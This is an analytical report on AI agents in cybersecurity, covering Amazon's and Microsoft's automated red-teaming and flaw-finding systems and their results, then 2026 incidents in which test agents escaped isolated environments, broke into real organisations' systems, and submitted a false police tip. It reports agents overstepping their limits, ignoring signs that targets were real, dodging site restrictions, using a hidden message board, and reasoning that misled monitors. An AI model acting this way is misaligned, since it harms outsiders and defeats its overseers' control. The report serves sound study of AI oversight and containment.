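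Keeping track of authorised agents is a partial solution. AWS has a preview product that looks for unregistered agents so that their owners can claim them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving each agent a credential that other systems can verify, at least in critical infrastructure. They also recommend decoy systems that attract malicious agents. An employee's agent has little reason to touch a decoy, so activity there is more suspicious than elsewhere, though an agent that explores widely could still access one by accident.

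A credential identifies the agent but can't show whether someone has misdirected it. A prompt injection like those Google tested on Gemini could make an employee's registered agent act against the company while its credential stayed valid. Defenders would also have to check whether each action fits the agent's task, which is harder to write a rule for. A red team could test these checks by hijacking an agent the company has authorised, as well as by sending in its own.

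### Comparing the two approaches

| | Amazon's ATA | The agent Fabian proposes |
|---|---|---|
| What it automates | Variants of attack techniques, log searches, and writing and testing detection rules | Single stages of an intrusion at first, then the whole intrusion |
| Where the agents run | Isolated, temporary copies of production systems | Not specified |
| Who approves actions | People approve changes before they reach production | Not specified |
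| What the company has measured | Time per cycle, number of variants, and precision and recall in one example | No published results |

Amazon has the stronger evidence because it has a working system and some measurements, but it has tested a narrower question. In an isolated copy, Amazon can test whether a rule catches a technique, and agents can run risky commands without asking anyone first. The copy is poorly suited to testing how quickly tired analysts respond, or whether they can pick out an intruder among thousands of employees' agents, unless Amazon simulates those too.

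Google's human red team attacks real systems, which tests people and procedures as well as rules. If Google's agent did the same, its actions would be harder to approve. Having a person approve every command would slow the agent to human speed and defeat the purpose. Google could instead set limits in advance and have software enforce them, with a list of permitted targets and a way to stop the agent immediately. Google already creates artificial accounts for its red team to attack, as Fabian and Rosenblatt explain, and an agent could use them too.

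The detailed log that Google requires its red teamers to keep would also become more important. If an exercise and a real intrusion happened at the same time, both at machine speed, the blue team would need to tell them apart within minutes. The log would have to update in real time and be protected from changes by the agent.

Amazon's approach avoids most of these problems as long as the isolation holds. Amazon says the approach leaves "zero risk" to actual operations. That claim is too strong for any system that runs real attacks, and agents at other companies have escaped their test environments. A company could reduce the risk by testing each subagent in an isolated copy before it runs on the real network, and by using live exercises only to study aspects of people's behavior and response times that can't be measured in a copy.

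## Microsoft's agents for finding flaws in its own code

Microsoft has built AI agents that read the company's source code, look for flaws that could let intruders in, and try to prove that each flaw is real. Amazon's agents, by contrast, mostly test whether defenders would notice an intruder. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* introduced the system in May 2026 under the codename MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness. MDASH examines conventional software such as Windows, whereas Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks AI products.

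Several of its builders came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this two-year contest for systems that automatically find and repair software flaws. Team member Taesoo Kim, a Georgia Tech professor, now leads Microsoft's FORGE (Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation) Labs. In Microsoft's interview *From research to reality*, he recalls that the team used more than 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on a single OpenAI model during the contest.

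### How the agents divide the work

MDASH has more than 100 specialised agents, which run on several models and work in five stages:

1. Prepare: MDASH indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in.
2. Scan: auditor agents read the code and write up suspected flaws, with their evidence.
3. Validate: other agents argue for and against each suspected flaw.
4. Remove duplicates: MDASH merges reports that describe the same flaw.
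5. Prove: where the type of flaw allows it, an agent builds an input that triggers the flaw and runs it.

According to Kim, an agent simply told to find bugs spends a long time working out what counts as a bug, and it gets distracted if its prompt lists every type at once. Each specialist agent therefore looks for only one type of flaw. Microsoft designed the specialists by studying past flaws and the changes that fixed them. A general-purpose agent also runs on everything and catches more than half of all the bugs, though mostly shallow ones.

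*AI vulnerability discovery runs inside the Windows build pipeline* (Zorz, 2026) describes a research paper on a Microsoft system called Hyenas. Hyenas is probably MDASH or a version of it, because Microsoft credits MDASH with two of the same Windows flaws and reports the same totals for its work on Linux. Hyenas sends each function (a small unit of code) to a general auditor, an auditor that looks for variants of past bugs, and up to five specialists from a library of 151.

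In the validation stage, one agent imitates a software developer, who tends to insist that the program is behaving as intended. Another imitates someone who writes attacks, and it argues that the flaw is worth fixing. If they can't agree, MDASH marks the finding as less certain and spends more effort on it later. The agents can still reach the wrong conclusion if their models share a blind spot, as graders of jailbreaks sometimes do. Microsoft tries to reduce this risk by using a different model as an independent check.

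Triggering the flaw is a stronger test because it doesn't depend on any model's judgment. The proving agent has to show that an outsider's input can reach the flawed code and make it fail. For a PDF viewer, for instance, the agent would make a PDF that crashes it. Hyenas then repeats the test on a fresh machine. On Windows, it uses an ordinary user's account without debugging tools, so failures that depend on special access don't count.

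But a crash shows only that a flaw exists, not how much harm an attacker could do with it. A flaw may also be real even if an agent fails to trigger it.

### Results on known flaws

Most of the percentages Microsoft has published come from flaws that people already knew about. The table separates these from the new discoveries.

| Where the agents looked | Known or new flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|
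| A sample device driver | 21 known flaws, planted by Microsoft | Found all 21, with no false alarms |
| The Windows component clfs.sys, which manages log files | 28 known flaws from the past five years | Found 96% |
| The Windows component tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic | 7 known flaws from the past five years | Found all 7 |
| The CyberGym benchmark (May version of MDASH) | 1,507 known flaws, with a description of each | Reproduced 88.45% |
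| Six open-source projects (Hyenas) | 294 known flaws that became public after the model's training | Found 60.7% |
| Windows, May announcement | New | 16 flaws |
| Windows, total by December (Hyenas) | New | 225 flaws |
| About 5% of the Linux kernel | New | 33 flaws |

The planted flaws were a fair test in one respect, because Microsoft had never published the driver and no model could have learned the answers in training. But the company uses the driver to interview security researchers, so a good candidate can presumably find many of its flaws quickly, whereas real flaws in Windows have survived years of expert review.

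The results on past Windows flaws are harder to interpret. The models may have read about these flaws in training, and Microsoft may have studied some of them when it designed the specialists. The samples are also small. A system that finds only 65% of such flaws would still find all seven about 5% of the time (0.65^7). For clfs.sys, engineers had written an add-on that can build test files for that component. Microsoft credits the add-on with part of MDASH's result there, so MDASH may do worse on components that don't have one. Microsoft also warns that these figures don't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

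CyberGym draws its tasks from 188 open-source projects. In the version that Microsoft used, the agent receives the flawed code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce a flaw that someone has already found, which is easier than discovering one. MDASH scored 88.45%, about five points above the next-best published score. When MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, the description was usually vague, which shows how much the system relied on it.

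Of the tests with known answers, the Hyenas test is the closest to real discovery, because GPT-5.4, the model behind the agents, could not have learned about the flaws in training. Its 60.7% success rate is much lower than the 96% and 100% on past Windows flaws. The different code may explain some of the gap, but the lower figure is probably the better guide to how MDASH performs on unfamiliar software.

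Only 22.9% of the Hyenas reports matched one of the 294 flaws, so reviewers would have to read more than four reports for every match. The percentage understates the system's accuracy, because reports of real flaws that nobody had yet made public counted as misses. Researchers would have to check a sample of the unmatched reports by hand to estimate how many described real flaws.

### New flaws in Windows

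The 16 flaws in the May announcement were all in Windows networking and related services. Microsoft rated four of them Critical, the highest level on its scale, and 12 Important, the level below. All four Critical flaws could have let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and most of the 16 were reachable over a network without a password. Microsoft presented all 16 as part of that day's update, but details in the announcement show that it had fixed at least two of the Critical flaws in April.

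By June, teams responsible for Windows, the Azure cloud service and Microsoft's identity systems, which check who may log in to a network, were using MDASH in their regular security work. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* lists ten more flaws that the company fixed that month. Seven could have let an attacker run code, and two of these scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws.

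MDASH's findings appear in the tools that engineers already use. An alert can show up beside the relevant lines of code, and a serious finding can block a new build of a product until someone deals with the finding. In July, Endicott reported in *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do* (2026) that Microsoft was deploying MDASH across Windows and also using AI to draft fixes, with people still involved. Kim says many teams now scan their code before a release.

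Finding flaws before release should save a lot of work, because the engineer who wrote the code still remembers it and no customer has to install a fix. But the published counts cover flaws with a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Flaws that engineers fix before release usually don't get one, so the counts may leave out some of the system's most useful results.

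Microsoft's AI agents, called Hyenas, had found 225 Windows flaws with CVE numbers by December. *Microsoft's AI Hyenas Found 225 Hidden Windows Flaws* (Faisal, 2026) lists 13 as critical, 154 as high and 58 as medium severity. Microsoft has fixed all of them. This is evidence that the agents can find serious flaws that people had missed, and it is much better evidence than a benchmark score.

The total doesn't show how many flaws remain, or how much work people contributed. Microsoft says MDASH "helped researchers" find the first 16, so people may have done a lot of the work. A more informative measure would be the number of flaws outsiders later report in code MDASH has already scanned. If they keep finding serious ones as often as before, the agents are mostly adding to the list of known flaws without making the code much harder to attack.

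### Whether the system matters more than the model

Microsoft draws a broad conclusion from MDASH: "The model is one input. The system is the product." Microsoft has a commercial interest in this claim. The strongest models MDASH uses come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the system around them is Microsoft's own, and some customers were already trying it in a private preview.

Microsoft's first main argument in the May announcement is that MDASH got the top score on CyberGym with models anyone could use, so its lead presumably came from something other than the models. The second is that systems with a single model would miss two of the Critical flaws, because finding them required an agent to compare distant parts of the code. But Microsoft gives no results from running a single model on the same code.

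In June, Microsoft provided a better test by rerunning CyberGym with the same models after rebuilding the whole pipeline. The score rose to 96.5%. Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 tasks that the new pipeline had failed, and they solved between 19 and 23 of them.

| | Models used in May | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| May pipeline | 88.45% | not given |
| June pipeline | 96.5% | 97.8% to 98.1% (projected) |

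At face value, the new pipeline accounts for about 122 more solved tasks and the newer models for about 20 more. This is good evidence that the system matters, but for three reasons it doesn't establish that the system matters more than the model.

The June score counts any crash, including one caused by a flaw other than the one in the description. Microsoft does not describe the May score this way, so some of the improvement may come from a looser counting rule.

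The order of the changes also matters, because the newer models had only 52 tasks left to improve on, probably the hardest in the benchmark. With the May pipeline, these models might have solved many of the 122 tasks that Microsoft credits to the new pipeline, but the table has no result for that combination.

Finally, the projected scores assume that the newer models would still solve everything the older ones had. If they failed just 1.5% of those 1,455 tasks, they would lose about 22, which would cancel the gain. The older models might also have solved some of the 52 on another try. Microsoft could test both possibilities by running both sets of models on the full benchmark several times.

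In one part of the experiment, Microsoft kept the suspected flaws the same and changed only the model that tried to trigger them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 19 of the 52 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21, and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 on 23. These differences are small, and Microsoft cautions that they don't show which model is generally better at triggering suspected flaws.

Newer models helped more in the earlier scanning stage. In one task, the older models had warned vaguely that some other code might cause a problem, and the validating agents rejected the warning. GPT-5.5 named the exact sequence of steps, which the validators could check. Microsoft had planned to reduce such vagueness with better instructions and stricter formats. A stronger model can therefore sometimes replace additional engineering, and some of the system's advantage may disappear as models improve.

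OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also suggests that the model matters a great deal. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that the company's pipeline had confirmed 948 flaws in a single run, each of which could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run used an unreleased model specialised in cybersecurity and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more flaws. But its pipeline divides the work among agents much as MDASH does, so the result doesn't show that a strong model can succeed without such a system. The total isn't comparable with Microsoft's 33 Linux flaws, because the model, the pipeline and probably the amount of code all differed.

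A cleaner comparison would give different models the same tools and let them decide what to examine and what to report. *DeepBinary*, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), does this, and gives every agent an identical pair of virtual machines. Running the same models in DeepBinary's setup and in MDASH, on the same code and with the same budget, would show how much the MDASH pipeline adds to each. It might add much more to a weak model than to a strong one.

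### From Windows to the Linux kernel

FORGE Labs aims to automate the whole process of finding and fixing unknown flaws. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, October 2026) described how the lab was extending its research from Windows to the Linux kernel. This made the work harder in one way, because Microsoft can repair Windows itself but has to persuade outside Linux maintainers that a flaw is real and that a proposed fix is safe.

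The researchers scanned a single version of the kernel and covered about 5% of its code, including networking, file systems and security features. Zorz reports what happened to the findings:

- The agents triggered failures in 621 cases.
- Merging cases with the same cause left 355 distinct flaws.
- The researchers set aside 163 because they had little effect on security.
- They set aside another 133 that someone had already reported or fixed.
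- They sent the remaining 59 to the maintainers, with proposed fixes.
- By December, 33 had received CVE numbers, 24 of them for flaws rated critical or high.

All 621 cases had triggered a failure, yet fewer than one in ten led to a new report. Requiring a triggered failure removes false alarms, but people or other agents still have to decide whether a flaw is new and whether it matters.

Some of the 133 flaws that others had already dealt with probably appeared in the results only because the researchers were working from an older version of the code. But the overlap suggests that different searches often find the same flaws, which wastes reviewers' time. Defenders also can't assume that an undisclosed flaw is safe, because an attacker with similar tools could find it too.

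*Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports 38 accepted fixes by November 11. The researchers also showed that eight of the flaws could give an ordinary user full control of a machine, but have not released the exploit code.

Demonstrations like these are part of the lab's next project. Kim wants agents to work out what an attacker could achieve with each flaw, instead of stopping at a crash. This would help people decide what to fix first and test each fix afterwards. If the demonstration still works, the fix has failed. If it stops working, that is weaker evidence that the fix succeeded, because an attacker might reach the same flaw another way. Each working demonstration is also dangerous until most users have installed the fix.

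The lab also wants to examine programs whose source code it doesn't have, such as many device drivers. Kim lists two types of flaw that remain difficult for agents. In the first, a program leaks secrets through side effects such as timing. In the second, a program departs from a formal technical standard, which is hard for an agent to detect because it has to reason about the standard's exact wording and the much less orderly code at the same time.

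### When findings arrive faster than repairs

Someone has to confirm each reported flaw, judge its severity, write or review a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. Sorting and ranking the reports is called triage. Suppose the agents produce 30 reports a week and a team can handle 20. After half a year, 260 reports would be queued, and a new one would wait 13 weeks. Finding flaws faster would then improve safety only if the new reports were more serious than those already waiting.

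MDASH's last three stages exist largely to keep this queue short. Microsoft regards an unproven finding as little more than another entry in the backlog. But strict checks also discard real flaws. In the 52 CyberGym tasks that the June version failed, the scanning stage missed 8 flaws, the validators wrongly rejected 10, and the proving stage failed to trigger 34. Microsoft calls the proving stage the main bottleneck in real use as well. A team can accept unproven reports and spend more time on false ones, or reject them and leave some real flaws in place. Reading the extra reports is probably worth the time for a component that every Windows machine exposes to the internet.

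The strain is most visible in open-source projects, which receive reports from many companies and individuals at once. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that the number of kernel flaws with CVE numbers has risen steeply and that maintainers can barely keep up. One reviewer gave up some duties because of the volume of poor AI-written submissions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Microsoft's reports came with evidence and proposed fixes, so they should take less time to review, but the same limited group of people has to review them.

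AI can also help with repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the kernel recently received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, and OpenAI finds that maintainers are quickly repairing the flaws it found. These accounts don't necessarily conflict with the complaints, because how well the process works depends heavily on the quality of what the agents submit. A good fix saves the maintainer from writing one, but someone still has to read every submission and take the time to reject the bad ones.

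Disclosure adds a further delay. Researchers usually tell the maintainers about a flaw privately and give them time to fix it before publishing. With hundreds of flaws, this takes months. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes about 200 distinct crashes that its researchers found in the Linux kernel with AI help. Just over 20 of the bugs had CVE numbers, and the researchers were still reporting the rest. Sometimes the details come out too early. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that six Linux flaws became public in October, including one that had working attack code but no accepted fix.

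Microsoft avoids some of these problems with its own products because it controls the code, the fix and the release date, but its customers still have to install the fixes. The company's monthly update set a record in June with just over 200 fixes (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft breaks Patch Tuesday record with fixes for over 200 security flaws*). The July update had 622 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft just released its biggest Patch Tuesday ever*), and October's had 1,413 (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). MDASH can't have caused most of this growth, since Hyenas accounts for only 225 Windows flaws in total. Other AI tools and outside researchers probably contributed much of the rest.

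Microsoft combines the fixes for each product, so customers don't install 1,413 of them separately. But every fix changes code and might break something. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a problem, the chance of at least one problem is about 18% with 200 fixes and 76% with 1,413. Each company's risk would be lower because no company uses every product involved, but companies have more reason than before to test an update before installing it everywhere.

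That caution leaves machines exposed. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of a sample of business devices had installed an update two weeks after its release. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the fix changed, and AI agents can probably speed up that work too. A company that takes a month to install updates may therefore be most at risk between the release of a fix and its installation.

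## Test agents that acted outside their limits

Red teaming requires permission from the target's owner, but in 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into systems without it. The most serious cases came from cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer gives a model practice targets to measure how well it can attack, and turns off the safeguards that customers' versions have. An agent that can find flaws in practice systems can also find them in other companies' systems, so a mistake in the test can lead to a real intrusion.

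### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 difficult hacking tasks, in an environment without direct internet access. The models got out of the environment, looked for solutions to the tasks on other companies' systems, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI's first statement and later updates (2026) add that the models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. The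 agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, eight days after the agents started running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day and announced its involvement on July 21. In OpenAI's statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked the company for its collaboration but added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

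OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and some agents reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' heavy activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the damage and testing resumed, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

The tests contributed to the problem. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the extra attacks did not raise their scores.

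OpenAI has since locked away the research model, delayed its largest training runs and built more isolated test environments. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report broken or impossible tasks, and investing in using its own models to attack its test environments continuously.

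OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. The case also shows that keeping a dangerous model private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, protects outsiders only as long as the test environment contains the model.

### The intrusions in Anthropic's tests

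OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of records that its first search had missed. The table lists the four incidents by model release date, with the unreleased model last.

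| Model | Effect on outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised a real company but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly described the internet as simulated and continued |
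| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day the review began. It identified the first three incidents the next day and began notifying the organisations on July 27. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. The fourth incident happened in January and went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of evaluations, training and other work, and found no other case as serious.

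Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently taken real systems for part of the exercise, but it changed its mind in September. Researchers reran parts of Mythos 5's session with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models pursued their task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Even the research model may have stopped only by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

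In a simulated version of one of the situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still a high rate for models that had already been through Anthropic's safety training.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed behaviour this serious, a practical example of the blind spots in automated auditing. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

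Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This finding is also relevant to OpenAI's new safeguards. A developer that relies on such monitors should also use software to check where an agent is connecting, regardless of what the agent writes about it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has added to check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also set security requirements for outside firms that test unreleased models without safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved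 some teams to security work and required each to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. METR, an independent evaluation group, is investigating the four incidents.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute went wrong for another reason. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

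### The false police tip and other actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described less serious cases. In some, Claude ran commands on a server or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In others, it reached data that required a token or payment, or got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

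Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the Philadelphia police.

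The police did not know that an Anthropic AI model had submitted a bogus tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police sharply criticized the delay in detecting and reporting the tip. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on a false lead before learning where it came from.

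Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions. That seems right about the harm, but harm is a poor measure of how well Anthropic's controls worked when outsiders limited the damage. A spam filter run by someone else stopped the tip, and the public software repository's own security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour. Hugging Face's defenders likewise stopped OpenAI's agents.

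In most of the October cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given, which Anthropic calls persistence. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

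The detailed examples came from ordinary work, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures. But customers give agents vague instructions every day, so improving only the test instructions would hide the problem without fixing it.

### What "tens of thousands" of incidents means

In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The count comes from unnamed sources and includes both successful and failed attempts, in internal tests and in real use. Examples range from trying to avoid a monitor to hijacking a website. Most of the incidents are not known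 to have caused harm outside the companies.

Some of the incidents also came from tests similar to red teaming, in which the companies tried to make the models misbehave. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. Mills reports that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so the total number of attempts can be large even when the rate is low.

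Anthropic's own search used a much narrower definition. It covered 481 million records and found seven runs, across the four incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Neither count is a good estimate of the danger by itself, because the broader one mixes trivial attempts with serious breaches and the narrower one leaves out attempts that failed only because a barrier held. A useful count would separate attempts, escapes and effects on outsiders, and give the number of runs in which each could have happened.

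The total still matters because investigators have to read the cases to find the serious ones. By late September, OpenAI and outside researchers had disclosed other episodes, including the leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that its review was going more slowly than the company wanted. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

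Some at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, caused by an unusual test of an unreleased model. Other industry executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour, because they would have to anticipate every route a persistent agent might try. The Anthropic and UK incidents are evidence against the one-off view, although none involved hundreds of agents working together, as OpenAI's did.

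### Realistic tests and the risk to outsiders

An offensive test is most informative when it resembles a real attack. Real intruders can look things up and download tools from the internet, so a test without internet access may understate what a model can do. Developers also turn off safeguards, because otherwise the test would measure the safeguards along with the model. OpenAI found, for example, that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

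But each of these choices removes a safeguard that could stop a mistake from affecting outsiders, who never agreed to take part in a test the developer learns from. Google's rules limit its human red team to Alphabet's own systems, but an agent with open internet access can easily exceed a limit like this unless something outside the agent enforces it.

Hacking exercises often contain convincing details, so a real company's server may look much like a well-made fake. In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In these cases, models treated real systems as part of a test and attacked them, which is the reverse of the problem with models that recognise audits.

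Isolated copies, such as those Amazon uses to test its detection rules, greatly reduce the risk to outsiders. They are less useful for studying how an agent behaves on live websites, which is a real cost of Anthropic's suspension. Isolation can also fail, as it did at OpenAI, and small chances add up when developers run so many tests. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one intrusion in 100,000 would be

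1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^100,000 ≈ 99%

The same misunderstanding about internet access lay behind all three incidents, so the runs were not really independent. A single mistake can therefore expose thousands of runs, and correcting it once can make them safer.

Several precautions would make tests only slightly less realistic. Developers can check every connection before a test begins and tell the agent exactly which systems it may attack. Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The Opus 4.7 reruns provide some evidence for this, because the model attacked much less often after researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Mythos 5 responded less to warnings, so software should also enforce the list.

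Live monitoring also preserves most of a test's value, because a monitor that ends a run only when the agent leaves the permitted area does not make the agent worse at attacking the targets inside it. Giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible should help too, because much of the activity at OpenAI involved tasks that no model had solved. These measures take time and money, and OpenAI says that its stricter controls have slowed its research.

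### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal tests

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for developers on transparency and reducing risk. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, including testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers the summer's intrusions.

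The argument for exempting the intrusions from the Act is that they happened during tests, and that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was never going on sale. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases.

The opposing view is that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this view to people familiar with the Commission's thinking whom Bloomberg interviewed. On this view, a company that sells powerful models in the EU can't ignore the risks it creates while developing them. This argument is probably stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the Hugging Face incident and went on sale the same month, than for the research model.

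The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether this helps the Commission, because OpenAI and Anthropic intended to run their tests in isolation. A regulator could argue that a test took place in real-world conditions if it reached real companies. The developers could reply that the phrase covers only tests meant to run in those conditions.

Both readings have drawbacks. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Act does not apply when models have the fewest safeguards. If it covers very little, developers may run demanding tests less often or disclose less about them. Less disclosure would matter because much of what the public knows was volunteered by the two companies. The Commission could reduce the second problem by penalising poor containment and slow reporting rather than offensive testing itself.

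The inquiry became public in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported it. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission also asked whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

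On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate both companies, and that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or decided whether either company had broken the law.
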